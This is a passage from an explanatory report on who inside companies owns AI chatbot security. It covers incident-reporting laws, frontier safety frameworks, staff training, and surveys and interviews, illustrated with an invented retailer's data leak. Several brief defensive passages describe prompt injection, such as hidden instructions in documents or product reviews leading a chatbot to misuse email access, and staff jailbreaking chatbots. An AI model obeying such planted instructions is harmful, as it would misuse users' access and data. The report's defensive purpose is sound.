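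SB 53 regulates one kind of internal escalation. The largest developers must give staff who work on catastrophic risks an anonymous way to raise concerns, send monthly updates to anyone who raises one, and share the concerns with officers and directors at least quarterly. This is more specific than anything the GDPR requires for a complaint about a leaked address. But it wouldn't help a support agent at a furniture shop, and a quarterly report to directors is far too slow to contain a leak.

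New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. Agreed amendments brought its scope close to that of California's law. According to Hochul's announcement, large developers will have 72 hours to report an incident after determining that it occurred, compared with 15 days in California. A developer could delay the start of the 72 hours by taking longer to decide that an incident occurred.

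None of these four laws generally requires a company to call the police because a user seems to be planning violence. That decision is largely a matter of company policy. OpenAI, for example, applies its own threshold.

### One leak and six deadlines

The retailer built its chatbot on a large provider's model, and its original leak shows how little of this applies to a typical deployer.

| Rule | Who must report | Time allowed | Status in December 2026 | Does the leak start it? |
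|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, notice to the authority | Controller of the data | 72 hours from awareness | In force | Yes, unless risk to people is unlikely |
| GDPR, notice to affected people | Controller of the data | Without undue delay | In force | Only if the risk is high |
| AI Act, Article 73 | Maker of a high-risk system | 2 to 15 days from awareness | No practical effect before December 2027 | No |
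| AI Act, Article 55, with the code | Provider of a highly capable model | 2 to 15 days from learning of the model's involvement | In force | Almost certainly not |
| SB 53 | Frontier developer | 15 days from discovery, or 24 hours if lives are at risk | In force | No |
| RAISE Act | Large frontier developer | 72 hours from determining that an incident occurred | Due on 1 January 2027 | No |

The fourth row needs a caveat because data protection is a fundamental right in the EU, so a lawyer could argue that a privacy breach involving the model meets the definition of a serious incident. Gomez and colleagues criticise this part of the definition as hard to test, because someone would first have to list all the relevant obligations and work out what breaking each one looks like in a developer's data. One miscopied digit is a weak case anyway, and the provider wouldn't know about it unless the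 retailer reported it.

On the strict reading of the GDPR, the retailer became aware at 15:00 on Monday, when the customer complained, so its 72 hours to report the breach ended at 15:00 on Thursday. The engineer called the security team at 11:00 on Tuesday, 20 hours into that period. The permanent fix was ready at 13:00 on Thursday, so a retailer that waited for it before calling its lawyers would have had only two hours left to write the notice.

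The retailer could argue that its deadline should be counted from a later time. A chatbot can make up a believable customer, so a screenshot of its answer is weaker evidence than a misdirected letter, and the company needed to check whether the order was real. If it became aware only when the engineer found the conversation in the logs, it had until about 11:00 on Friday. The guidelines do allow time for a short investigation, but nobody was investigating for most of those 20 hours, so I would not expect a regulator to be sympathetic.

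Weekends make this worse. If the complaint had arrived at 15:00 on a Friday and waited until 11:00 on Monday, the strict reading would leave four hours to search the logs, assess the risk and notify the authority. Whether notice is due at all may depend on what the search finds. One address shown to one honest customer may pose little risk, but hundreds of addresses, or one belonging to someone hiding from a violent ex-partner, would pose more. A support agent doesn't need to know this law, but she does need a menu option for "shows someone else's details" that sends the complaint straight to someone who knows it.

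### What developers promise in their own policies

SB 53 and the EU code also require the largest developers to write down how they manage severe risks, such as help with biological weapons or large-scale hacking. These documents, often called frontier safety frameworks, are a poor guide to how a provider would handle the retailer's leak, but they show how specific AI developers are willing to be about who makes decisions and how warnings reach those people.

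In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve such frameworks against 65 criteria drawn from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. They rated each criterion on a seven-point scale from 0% for no mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. One researcher scored the governance criteria, another scored the rest, and two more reviewed the results for consistency. The median overall score was 18%, and the highest was Anthropic's 34%.

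Two of the criteria are relevant to companies that deploy chatbots: whether a framework names the people responsible for each risk, and whether it sets out escalation procedures for incidents.

| Company | Named risk owners | Escalation procedures |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 75% | 10% or less |
| NVIDIA | 50% | 75% |
| Anthropic | 50% | 50% |
| xAI | 25% | 50% |
| G42 | 25% or less | 50% |
| Google DeepMind, Meta, Naver, Cohere | 25% or less | 10% or less |

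OpenAI, Amazon and Magic also scored 25% or less for naming risk owners. NVIDIA did best on escalation because it commits to regular safety drills that test its emergency plans. Microsoft's framework names senior executives as responsible but barely covers how an incident would reach them. The retailer could make the same mistake by appointing its head of product as the chatbot's owner without changing the support agent's menu.

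The scores measure what the documents contain, so a company will score badly if it keeps good procedures private and well if it publishes good procedures but ignores them. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge both problems. As an example of a company not following its published framework, they cite xAI, which released its Grok 4 model without the accompanying report on evaluations, although its framework had committed it to sharing such results. The scoring also involves judgement, and the researchers' organisation, SaferAI, helped write G42's framework. NVIDIA's score of 75% for escalation is therefore evidence that it has made a fairly detailed promise, but it doesn't measure how long an engineer's warning takes to reach someone who can act on it.

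Stelling and colleagues give lower marks for wording such as "may consider" or "as appropriate", because outsiders can't tell whether a company has kept such a commitment. Some frameworks have become less definite. In its February 2025 draft, xAI promised to notify law enforcement immediately in certain emergencies, but by August it said only that it "may" do so. Google DeepMind named three internal councils that could be involved in governance in its second framework, then replaced them with an "appropriate governance function" in its third. The scores already reflect both changes. Anthropic's scores are out of date because they describe a May 2025 policy that it replaced in February 2026. In the new version, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development unilaterally, and it published a long explanation of why.

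Companies have reasonable arguments for keeping some discretion. Nobody knows exactly which safeguards will work on future models, and a measure fixed in advance may turn out to be useless or harmful. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has argued that fixed thresholds could put a careful company at a disadvantage if its competitors proceed with weaker safeguards. Precise promises also carry more legal risk than vague ones, because SB 53 allows fines of up to $1 million when a large developer breaks its own framework. The law may therefore discourage some of the detail that would make the frameworks useful.

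These arguments are much stronger for technical safeguards than for ownership and escalation. A company may not know what its next model will be able to do, but it knows which employees can shut a model down. It can name one of them as responsible, name a deputy for weekends, and still let both decide how to respond to an incident. Stelling and colleagues' results fit this view. A company that adopted the best existing promise on every governance criterion would score 75%, while the median score is 20%, so most of what the typical framework lacks already appears in other companies' frameworks.

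## What role-specific training covers

The example matrix for the furniture retailer only helps if each team knows how to do its assigned tasks. The UK government and ETSI, a European standards body, have published requirements for training staff in AI security. EU law also requires training, but in much looser terms.

### The UK code and the European standard

The UK government's *Code of Practice for the Cyber Security of AI* (2025) is voluntary. For companies that adopt it, "shall" marks a requirement and "should" a recommendation. The first of its 13 principles sets four training requirements:

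- Security training includes material on AI, which the company reviews and updates regularly.
- Each person's AI security training fits their role.
- All staff keep up with new AI threats and, where possible, the defences against them.
- Developers learn secure coding and system design for AI.

The code also recommends that companies encourage employees to report possible security risks in AI systems.

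ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (2025) turned the code into a European standard with almost identical training provisions. National standards bodies had until 30 September 2026 to adopt it and withdraw any conflicting standards. Companies can choose whether to follow it, unless a law or contract requires them to.

Both documents assign duties to types of company, such as "developers" and "system operators". The furniture retailer fits both types because it built its chatbot and runs it. But neither document divides these duties among departments, so a product manager can't look up which ones to train for.

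Sotiropoulos's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice*, which the UK government commissioned, gives more detail. ETSI published an adapted version as its *Guide to Cyber Security for AI Models and Systems* (2025). One example in the guidance is a small shop whose chatbot recommends products and tracks orders, much like the furniture retailer's. Basic training for a chatbot like this covers how AI works, personal and confidential data, made-up answers, and the danger of relying on the chatbot too much. It also teaches staff how to watch for threats and where to report them.

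The guide lists engineers, chief information security officers, risk officers and IT operations staff for role-specific training. The table compares this list with the five functions that usually share responsibility for a chatbot.

| Function | What staff need to learn | Closest published basis | On the guide's role list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering | Secure coding, limits on tools and data, testing for prompt injection | Explicit requirement in the UK code and ETSI's standard | Yes |
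| Product | Launch criteria, when to withdraw a feature | General duties to assess and test AI systems | No |
| Compliance | Which incidents to report, to whom and by when | The reporting laws themselves; regulatory training for security chiefs | Only through risk officers |
| Customer support | Recognising a security report, saving the conversation, passing it on | General duty to keep all staff aware of threats | No |
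| Security team | Investigating model behaviour, containing an incident | Response training for security chiefs; logging requirements | Only through its chief |

### The EU's AI literacy duty

Article 4 of the EU AI Act covers providers and deployers of AI systems whether or not the system is high-risk, so it applies to a shop with a chatbot in the EU. It originally required them to ensure, as far as they could, that staff and others operating the system for them had enough "AI literacy", which broadly means being able to use AI in an informed way and understanding its risks. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed encouraging AI literacy instead of requiring it, according to Digital Watch's *AI Act strengthens training rules despite 2025 Digital Omnibus reforms*.

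The final amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, kept the AI literacy duty in a weaker form. The law firm Lewis Silkin calls it "mandatory but measured" in *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). According to AI Campus' *EU AI Act* (2026), companies must still take measures to support AI literacy, but they don't have to guarantee that each person reaches a particular level.

This is a weak basis for security training. A retailer could plausibly comply with a general course on writing good prompts and checking the answers, even if no one who took it learned where to report a leaked address.

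### Engineers and product managers

More training material has been published for engineers than for any other role. The main skills ETSI's guide recommends teaching them are secure coding, threat modelling (working out in advance how someone might attack a system) and red teaming (attacking the system themselves to find weaknesses). For a chatbot, the guide uses OWASP's list of ten risks as a starting point. Small companies can teach secure coding through written coding standards, code reviews and mentoring instead of a formal course.

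The guide's main example of secure coding for chatbots is checking users' input to reduce prompt injection. This is worth teaching, but David C's argument about endless rewording suggests that engineers should spend more time learning to limit what a manipulated model can do. The UK code supports this by requiring companies to give an AI system only the permissions it needs on other systems, and to assess the risks of those permissions.

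The retailer's engineers could practise by asking the order-lookup tool for another customer's order and checking that it rejects the request. That test would have caught the original leak before release. Engineers trained only on prompt injection might have missed it, since the customer had asked an ordinary question about her lamp.

Product managers have to piece their training together from duties that the documents give to the whole company. ETSI's standard requires a company to record what business problem an AI system would solve, and what security risks it would bring, before deciding to build it. The company must also test the system before launch, and should treat a major update as a new version that needs new tests. For a product manager, these duties translate into questions to ask before approving order lookup:

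- Do customers need this in the chatbot, or would a link to their account page do?
- Who has tested whether it shows other people's orders, and what did they find?
- Who can switch it off at the weekend?

The standard requires an incident management plan and recommends being able to return the system to a known good state, but it gives no criteria for deciding when to withdraw a feature. Brennen's advice to write a containment plan before launch would fill this gap, provided product managers learn what is in the plan. The retailer's product manager had good reason to worry about jammed phone lines, but that risk should have been weighed against the risk of leaked addresses before launch.

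### Compliance staff and responders

Compliance staff mainly need to learn which incidents the company must report and when each deadline starts. ETSI's guide includes regulatory compliance in the training for security chiefs, and risk frameworks and threat modelling in the training for risk officers. Neither quite prepares someone to handle a support agent's call about a screenshot when 20 of the 72 hours the GDPR allows for reporting a breach may already have passed.

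A published course on law and compliance in AI security comes closer. Its chapter *Cybersecurity Aspects of Artificial Intelligence* teaches learners to distinguish existing risks that AI makes worse, new risks from training data and inputs, and new risks from the algorithms themselves. But the chapter defines cybersecurity as protection against deliberate interference. The retailer's leak involved none and may still have been reportable. A prank that makes the chatbot swear is an attack but probably isn't reportable. Compliance training should include both cases so that staff don't treat "attack" and "reportable incident" as the same thing.

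Incident responders depend on records that other people decide to keep. ETSI's standard requires companies to log what users and the system do, partly to support incident investigations. For chatbots, ETSI's guide adds keeping every version of the system prompt, recording which documents the software fetched, and saving dated copies of smaller document collections.

With these records, responders can learn to investigate a chatbot systematically. They start with the logged conversation, then restore the prompt and documents in use at the time, repeat the question many times, and change one part of the system at a time. At the retailer, the logged conversation alone might have been enough, because comparing the order number the customer typed with the number the model sent to the lookup tool would have revealed the miscopied digit. A responder who saw only the final answer might have spent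 a day looking for a fault in the website's login system.

### Customer support

None of these documents gives support staff much specific guidance. ETSI's guide comes closest, suggesting a report template for chatbot problems such as leaks and inappropriate answers. It also recommends training employees to report risks, handling their reports openly and recognising those who make them. This advice suits employees who notice a problem themselves, but support agents have the harder job of spotting one in a customer's description of something else.

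Training could start with examples such as these, which are invented:

| What the customer writes | What it may be | Where to send it |
|---|---|---|
| "I asked about my lamp and got somebody else's sofa." | A leak | Security, immediately |
| "Your chatbot emailed me a link I never asked for." | An attack using the chatbot's email tool | Security, immediately |
| "It told my son how to make a weapon." | Misuse | Security, immediately |
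| "It promised delivery in two days and it took nine." | A wrong answer | Product |

The agent doesn't need to know the cause, because finding it is the security team's job. Some reports will be false alarms, but the retailer can tolerate quite a few because an engineer can usually check within minutes whether an order exists.

Agents also need to learn how to save evidence. They should record the time and the conversation's reference number and keep the customer's screenshot, because the logs may not last. They should not start by retyping the customer's question to see what happens, since that might expose someone else's data. The report should go into a restricted queue, because a screenshot of a leaked address is itself personal data, and attackers in the 2025 breach of the chatbot supplier Drift reached its customers' support tickets.

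### What other staff do with chatbots

Staff outside these five functions can also cause incidents, often with chatbots their employer didn't build. Grosse and Ebert (2025), in *Prevalence of Security and Privacy Risk-Inducing Usage of AI-based Conversational Agents*, measured how often people do things that could make an attack or leak easier. In June and July 2024, they screened 3,270 UK adults, chosen to be representative by age, gender and ethnicity, and found that 36% used a chatbot such as ChatGPT at least weekly. They analysed detailed answers from 906 of these regular users, 601 of whom used chatbots at work.

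| Behaviour | At work | In leisure time |
|---|---|---|
| Uploading content that someone else created | 39% | 35% |
| Giving the chatbot access to other programs, such as email | 24% | 16% |
| Doing both | 12% | 8% |
| Never removing sensitive details from what they enter | 19% | 26% |

Training would be most useful for the 12% who did both at work. Uploading other people's documents is normal office work, and a ban would stop staff from using the chatbot to summarise a supplier's contract. The danger is greater when the chatbot can also read or send email, because hidden instructions in a document could make it misuse that access. Staff can learn to disconnect the chatbot from their email before giving it a document from outside, which is easier to follow than a general warning to be careful.

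Another simple topic for training is what happens to the data users enter. More than half of the regular users didn't know that providers could use their inputs to improve models, and about three-quarters weren't sure whether they could opt out. But at least 92% of those who used chatbots at work said they never entered passwords, bank details or passport numbers into them, so a course mostly about passwords may repeat what staff already know.

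Just over a quarter of the regular users had tried to jailbreak a chatbot, meaning to get it to do something it had refused to do. They cited entertainment, curiosity about the chatbot's limits and a need for particular information about equally often. One was writing a book with a gory scene. Responders should therefore not assume that an employee seen arguing with a chatbot in the logs is an attacker.

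These figures are self-reported, and some people may not have noticed or admitted sharing something sensitive. They also cover behaviour that could help an attacker, not actual incidents, and Grosse and Ebert note that real exploits appeared to be rare. The shares may be quite different two years later, now that far more people use AI agents that can act in other programs.

### How companies choose and judge training

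In large companies, a full-time security awareness manager may decide what staff learn. Between May and September 2023, Hielscher and Parkin interviewed 15 of these managers, with experience in large organisations in Europe, for *What Keeps People Secure is That They Met The Security Team* (2024). Such managers typically run campaigns themselves or buy outside products, such as simulated phishing emails that test whether employees click.

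The managers mainly aimed to get employees engaged with security, and they treated positive feedback as a sign of success. Neither engagement nor positive feedback directly shows that the company has become more secure. A support team could attend and enjoy every session and still send the next report of a leaked address to the product queue. An earlier study of US government programmes, which Hielscher and Parkin cite, found that managers there also judged effectiveness by engagement with training and attendance at events.

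Still, these measures may understate how much engagement matters for reporting. A support agent who has met the security lead knows whom to call and probably worries less about looking foolish if the report turns out to be nothing. Hielscher and Parkin recommend giving awareness managers a clearer role as advocates for employees, including by pushing for security that is easier to use. At the retailer, such a manager might have asked support staff what got in their way and learned that the menu option was missing.

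The 15 interviews show how these managers think about their work, but not how common their views are. The researchers recruited them through a professional conference in Germany, personal contacts and referrals, and chose only people who worked on awareness full time. In many organisations, awareness work is a small part of someone's job. Among US government awareness managers, about 90% did it part time, and 55% spent less than a quarter of their time on it. A part-time manager is unlikely to write a separate chatbot course for each of five functions, so a furniture retailer would probably do better with one shared course and a short practical exercise for each team.

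### Rehearsing an incident together

Companies use tabletop exercises to check whether teams work well together, which separate courses can't show. In these exercises, people talk through their response to an invented incident. The UK code requires companies to test their incident management plans, and a tabletop exercise is one way to do it.

In 2024, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) ran the federal government's first exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. More than 50 experts met for four hours at a Microsoft office in Reston, Virginia. They came from companies including OpenAI, NVIDIA, Amazon Web Services and Cisco, and from agencies including the FBI and the National Security Agency. Participants worked through how they would share information and coordinate their response to a simulated attack involving an AI system.

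According to CISA's *Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative (JCDC) Artificial Intelligence Cyber Tabletop Exercise Series*, the exercises' aims included examining how companies respond to a multistage AI incident and finding weaknesses in their plans. CISA used the lessons to draft a playbook for cooperation between companies and government, then tested the draft in a second exercise that included critical infrastructure operators that were adding AI to their systems.

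Testing a draft before relying on it is good practice for any company. But CISA's announcement, issued the day after the first exercise, gives no results, such as how long decisions took or which warnings failed to reach the right people. Most of the praise in it comes from participating companies, several of which sell AI security products. The exercise rehearsed cooperation between organisations, so it shows little about whether a support agent can reach the security lead in her own company.

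A retailer could rehearse that in an hour. The facilitator gives the support agent an invented complaint and starts a clock. The engineer receives the logs only after asking for them, and halfway through, the facilitator announces that the security lead is on a flight. The exercise ends when someone with authority has ordered the tool shut off and the compliance officer has said when the 72 hours began. The retailer can time each step and compare the results with the next rehearsal.

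Everyone at a rehearsal expects an incident, however, so it can't show whether the agent would recognise the same complaint during normal work. To test that, the retailer would have to add an invented complaint to the support queue without warning, much as companies already do with simulated phishing emails.

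## Surveys and interviews on who owns AI security

A company can use a tabletop exercise to test whether its staff could switch off a chatbot in time. In surveys, hundreds or thousands of people answer similar questions, but they report only what they believe about their employers. Results from the best-known surveys on AI security differ on which department is in charge.

### How quickly companies could stop an AI system

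ISACA (2026), a professional association for people who work in IT audit, security, governance and privacy, polled more than 3,400 people in these fields worldwide. It asked how quickly their organisation could halt an AI system because of a security incident. More than half (56%) did not know, 32% thought it would take 60 minutes or less, and 7% thought it would take longer.

In the same poll, only 12% of respondents said their organisation had a documented process for shutting down or overriding AI systems and tested it regularly, ISACA reports. Another 39% didn't know whether such a process existed, according to IDM's *Most AI Initiatives miss Expected ROI*. About half said either that there was no process or that nobody tested it regularly. Among people who knew the answer, roughly one in five reported a regularly tested process.

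That is still a low share. CoSAI wants companies to test the off switch for their most autonomous agents every month or after each release, and few seem to test nearly that often. But ISACA asked about AI systems in general, and a company could reasonably decide not to rehearse switching off a tool that drafts emails.

The 56% figure is harder to interpret, because an auditor may not know how long a shutdown takes even if an engineer at the same organisation does. A "don't know" from the person who would direct the response is much more worrying, but ISACA's totals combine the two. In a separate release on its 681 European respondents, surveyed in February 2026, ISACA reports that 59% didn't know how quickly they could halt a system and 21% could do it within half an hour. Some of the 59% may work at organisations that can halt a system quickly, so these figures don't establish the release's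 suggestion that a compromised system could run unchecked for more than half an hour at most organisations.

The question also does not specify when to start counting. At the furniture retailer, an engineer and a security lead could both have answered correctly, the engineer with "within 60 minutes", counting from the order to switch off the tool, and the security lead with "more than 60 minutes", counting from the engineer's call.

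### Four surveys on who is responsible

ISACA also asked who would be ultimately responsible if an AI system caused harm or a serious error. The most common answer was the board or executives, at 28%. Another 18% named the chief information officer (CIO), who runs IT, or the chief technology officer, and 13% named the chief information security officer (CISO). One in five didn't know.

The Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit industry body, surveyed 300 IT and security professionals online in summer 2025. Its *Governance Maturity Is Strongest Predictor of AI Readiness and Responsible Innovation* (2025) reports that 53% said security teams led on protecting AI. Deployment was less concentrated, with dedicated AI teams, IT departments and groups drawn from several departments all involved, according to Help Net Security's *Governance maturity defines enterprise AI confidence*. Google paid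 for the survey and helped write the questions.

Proofpoint's *The State of AI Security 2025* (2025) points the other way. It asked 275 security and business leaders who had "primary responsibility for AI security" in their organisation and let them choose one answer:

- CIO or IT organisation: 29%
- Chief data officer: 17.4%
- Infrastructure or operations team: 15%
- CISO or security organisation: 14.5%
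- Chief technology officer or engineering: 12.3%
- Shared responsibility: 10.1%

Proofpoint sells security software. Supply & Demand Chain Executive's *State of AI Security Report* shows that the survey originally came from Acuvity, an AI security company. Acuvity's co-founder now leads AI security at Proofpoint.

The most recent of the four studies is WitnessAI's *2026 Enterprise AI Risk Survey* (2026). WitnessAI, which sells software for monitoring companies' use of AI, commissioned The Harris Poll to question 100 top executives and 200 vice presidents at organisations with at least 1,000 employees in spring 2026. Lagonsin (2026) reports in *AI security incidents cost large firms millions, study finds* that 30% named the CIO or IT leader as primarily responsible for managing AI risk, while 15% named the CISO or the security function. Asked who would be primarily liable if an AI agent caused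 financial or regulatory harm, 26% named the CIO and 6% the CISO.

| Survey | Who answered | Question | Share naming the security chief or team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud Security Alliance | IT and security professionals | Who leads on protecting AI? | 53% |
| Proofpoint | Security and business leaders | Who has primary responsibility for AI security? | 14.5% |
| WitnessAI | Executives and vice presidents at large organisations | Who is primarily responsible for managing AI risk? | 15% |
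| WitnessAI | The same people | Who is primarily liable if an agent causes harm? | 6% |
| ISACA | IT audit, security, governance and privacy professionals | Who is ultimately responsible for harm or serious error? | 13% |

### Why the answers conflict

Survey results differ partly because the questions cover different jobs. At the furniture retailer, engineering and product staff launched the chatbot, the security lead would protect it, and the head of product might be accountable for what it did. Three surveys could each record a different owner of AI security there and all be correct.

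WitnessAI's results are the best evidence that wording matters, because the same people answered both questions. The share naming security fell from 15% to 6% when the question changed from managing risk to liability for harm, while the CIO's share barely moved. A respondent might easily think the CISO should manage a risk but someone more senior should take the blame.

Wording explains much less of the gap between the Cloud Security Alliance's 53% and Proofpoint's 14.5%. Both surveys date from 2025 and asked, in effect, who is in charge of securing AI. If respondents had been chosen at random, chance would normally move a result by at most six percentage points in samples of about 300.

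Differences in who was surveyed probably explain much of this. The Alliance surveyed only IT and security professionals, who see the daily work of protecting systems and may credit their own team. Proofpoint's sample included business leaders, who may think first of whoever controls the budget. Answers also vary by job level. In WitnessAI's survey, 68% of top executives said they had full confidence in their view of the company's AI tools and agents, compared with 46% of vice presidents overseeing implementation. Heimdal, another security company, surveyed 1,000 IT professionals. According to its release, published by TechRound, 29% of senior respondents in the US said their organisation had AI risk under control, compared with 7% of the mid-level staff managing that risk.

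The results also depend on which answers a survey offers. Proofpoint offered two options that many companies would consider IT, "CIO/IT Org" and "Infrastructure/Operations Team", which together drew 44%. In companies where the security team reports to the CIO, a respondent could reasonably choose either the CIO or the CISO. Other companies have no CISO. Deloitte, the consulting firm, found that 49% of organisations in its 2026 survey had one, up from 31% in 2023.

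Proofpoint's report emphasizes that CISOs ranked fourth, but one different answer could have tied them with the infrastructure team. Of the 275 respondents, about 40 (14.5%) chose CISOs and about 41 (15%) chose the infrastructure team. The CIO's lead is much more reliable. WitnessAI's similar figures a year later also suggest that executives tend to see AI as IT's job, although its question covered all AI risk, not just security.

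These results don't show that ownership is unclear inside any particular company. Proofpoint calls its results "fragmented ownership", but each company may have a clear owner, such as the CIO at one and the chief data officer at another. Only the 10.1% who answered "shared responsibility" described a division within their own company, and those companies may still have written down who does what, for instance in a RACI matrix. ISACA's finding that 20% didn't know who would be responsible for harm is closer to a measure of confusion. A better survey would ask the product manager, the engineer and the security lead at each company the same question and count how often their answers matched.

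### What sponsors do with the numbers

The four organisations that ran or sponsored these surveys have a commercial interest in the subject. Google, Proofpoint and WitnessAI sell security products. ISACA sells training and credentials in AI audit, security and risk, and recommends them at the end of its release on the poll.

A survey's sponsor can influence what readers take away by how it summarises the answers. Proofpoint's summary says that 39% of organisations "lack any form of AI governance", but the chart behind this claim shows that only 3% have none. The other 36% are made up of 16% with ad hoc practices and 20% with a defined framework, which is a form of governance by most people's standards. The report also labels its question about the most likely incidents "select one only", although the answers add up to about 300%, so respondents must have been able to choose several. This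 doesn't affect the ownership question, whose answers add up to 98%, but it is a reason to check the charts before quoting the headlines.

Sellers can also use opposite results to support similar advice. In its release, the Alliance treats the security team's lead as a sign that security is now integral to AI, while Proofpoint presents the CISO's low ranking as part of an "ownership crisis". A reader of either could conclude that their company needs to spend more on AI security.

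At a security conference in March 2026, Stephen Vintz, co-chief executive of the security company Tenable, warned of a "responsibility gap" over AI. He said data scientists own the models, another team owns deployment, product staff own the integration and lawyers own compliance, while security staff are left to protect systems they neither designed nor fully control (ITPro, *Tenable co-CEO Stephen Vintz says enterprises need to get serious*, 2026). He recommended "exposure management", which Tenable sells.

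His description of the division of labour is plausible, and it resembles the furniture retailer's. But giving security clear ownership would not have prevented the leak in one of his own examples. A large financial institution gave staff an AI assistant for summarising documents, and a configuration mistake let thousands of employees retrieve sensitive material they should not have seen. The security team had set up the assistant and already owned it. A second team might have prevented the leak by checking the settings.

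### What government surveys add

The UK government has no AI security product to sell, and its survey used a much better sample. For the *Cyber security breaches survey 2025/2026* (2026), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT) and the Home Office, the research company Ipsos surveyed 2,112 randomly selected UK businesses between August and December 2025, mostly by telephone. Ipsos weighted the answers to represent businesses across the country. The survey left out sole traders and businesses with no IT or online presence.

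About 31% of businesses were using AI, adopting it or actively considering it. Of these, 24% had security practices or processes to manage its risks, 38% planned to introduce some within a year, and 31% had no plans to. Only businesses in this group were asked about security practices, so the 24% represents about 7% of all businesses.

An earlier government survey, DSIT's *AI Cyber Security Survey* (2024), found that 40% of businesses using AI had security practices that explicitly covered it, 47% had none and 13% were unsure. The drop from 40% to 24% in the later survey is not evidence that practice got worse, because the 40% covers only businesses already using AI, whereas the 24% includes those still considering it. The 2024 survey also deliberately included extra medium and large businesses and did not correct for this, so DSIT warns that its results don't represent businesses in general.

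The earlier survey did include a question about what these practices were. Of the businesses that had them or intended to, 29% couldn't say. The most common answer, from 27%, was "firewalls for AI", which could mean almost anything and would be little help to a support agent with a screenshot of a stranger's address. A "yes" to a question about security practices may therefore be weak evidence of how a business would handle an incident.

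Neither government survey included a question about who owns AI security. The newer one measured some of the arrangements an incident response would depend on, but only for cyber security in general.

| Arrangement | All businesses | Large businesses (250 or more staff) |
|---|---|---|
| A board member responsible for cyber security | 31% | 68% |
| A formal incident response plan | 25% | 76% |

Across all businesses, 39% had assigned incident roles to individuals and 34% had written guidance on whom to notify. In retail and wholesale, the furniture retailer's sector, only 20% had a board member responsible for cyber security. DSIT notes that some businesses have no formal board, which lowers these figures.

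Many small companies don't face a choice between CIO and CISO. Ipsos asked each business for the person most responsible for cyber security. In businesses with fewer than ten staff, this was often the chief executive (22%) or the owner (16%), and in those with 10 to 49 staff it was most often an office manager (26%). About 70% of medium-sized businesses (50 to 249 staff) used an outside security provider. Proofpoint's list of possible owners doesn't include outside providers, although they may be the first to notice an attack.

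Even among the people most responsible, 22% didn't know whether their business had cyber insurance. People are often unsure about arrangements they have never had to use, so the uncertainty behind ISACA's 56% seems less specific to AI. Not knowing about insurance may do little harm, because someone can look up the policy the next day, but staff need to know right away how to switch off a leaking chatbot.

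The vendors' cost figures are much higher than those in the government survey. In WitnessAI's survey, 21% of respondents said their most significant AI security incident had cost $1 million or more. In the government survey, medium and large UK businesses reported a median cost of £30 for their most disruptive breach or attack, and 95% reported £10,000 or less. These figures aren't directly comparable, since WitnessAI asked only about large organisations and most of the UK attacks were phishing. The government also cautions that a survey of this size measures rare, very expensive incidents poorly. Still, a retailer planning its budget shouldn't treat a million-dollar chatbot incident as typical.

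### Why responsibility gets lost: interviews with model builders

Surveys can count the companies where nobody clearly owns AI security, but interviews are better at explaining how the work ends up not being done. In *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy*, Mink, Kaur and colleagues (2023) interviewed 21 people who built machine learning models or prepared data for them. They asked why companies rarely defended these models against attacks such as inputs crafted to fool a model, corrupted training data, and repeated queries meant to extract training data. Nearly half had not heard of this kind of attack, and only one had ever put a defence in place.

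The study predates most company chatbots built on language models. Its participants mainly worked on systems that forecast sales, classified images or recommended products. But three of the barriers it found concern how companies organise work, and a retailer with a chatbot could face all three.

One problem was that teams worked in isolation. A data scientist who managed a team in banking had never worked on a project with the company's security team and said the two groups lived in "two different sets of worlds". The people who collected data often didn't know what model it was for, and the people who trained the model often didn't know whether anyone had checked the data. This matters because an attack can enter through one team's work and do its damage in another's. For example, if a sofa review contains a hidden instruction, whoever runs the reviews page may not know that the chatbot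 reads it, and the chatbot's engineers may assume that someone has already screened the reviews.

Only one of the 21 participants reported a dedicated team for attacks on models. "There's no person as such, responsible for the security," one participant said. When nobody had been assigned the work, some people acted on their own initiative, such as a software engineer who removed private information from a dataset without being asked. Others assumed security was the job of the security programmer, the web developers, the IT department or the company's owner.

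The banking manager wasn't worried about attacks on the models, because the security team would be the first line of defence. Mink and colleagues considered this confidence misplaced. Customers could query the models, and ordinary security measures would not stop them from extracting data that way. Each team could do its job well and still leave the model exposed. This resembles diffusion of responsibility, in which people do less because others could act.

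The third barrier was that security competed with other goals. Participants described short deadlines, expensive specialists and defences that made models less accurate. One said that a bank would not accept lower accuracy because it would lose money, so the security staff would have to adapt, not the modellers. Naming an owner doesn't remove this conflict, which the furniture retailer's product manager also faced over the phone lines.

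None of the 21 reported monitoring models for attacks. Some relied on clients to detect and report errors, then investigated. The study doesn't describe how those reports were passed on within the company, so it's unclear whether they got lost as the lamp customer's complaint did.

Mink and colleagues recruited through Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, and paid $89 for a 90-minute interview. People who take freelance work may have less contact with a company's security team than permanent employees do, which could exaggerate the isolation. The researchers interviewed only people on the modelling side, and security teams might have given a different account. However, they didn't mention security when recruiting, which made people with strong views on it less likely to volunteer. They wanted to identify the kinds of barrier that exist and make no claim about how common each one is.

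Some of the barriers have probably shrunk since 2023. Prompt injection has topped OWASP's list of risks for three years running, so an engineer building a chatbot today is much more likely to have heard of it. There is no similar reason to expect that deadlines and separate departments have become smaller barriers.

Newer interviews suggest that warnings can fail even when they reach the right person. Researchers held 44 in-depth interviews in October and November 2025 for the 2025/2026 government survey. Someone at a medium-sized wholesale or retail business described buying new customer-records software that didn't support multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The interviewee had pointed this out at the start, but the company adopted the software anyway. The company had decided to accept the risk, so sending the warning to someone else would not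 have changed the outcome. The same thing could easily happen with a chatbot.

### How managers set rules for staff chatbots

Managers could use company chatbot policies as one way to assign responsibility before anything goes wrong. Khojah, Mohamad and colleagues interviewed 11 managers, each from a different organisation, about rules for employees who use chatbots at work for *LLM Company Policies and Policy Implications in Software Organizations* (2025). Most were in Sweden, and the others were in Switzerland, India and the Netherlands. Their employers ranged from a tiny education company to large aviation and car companies.

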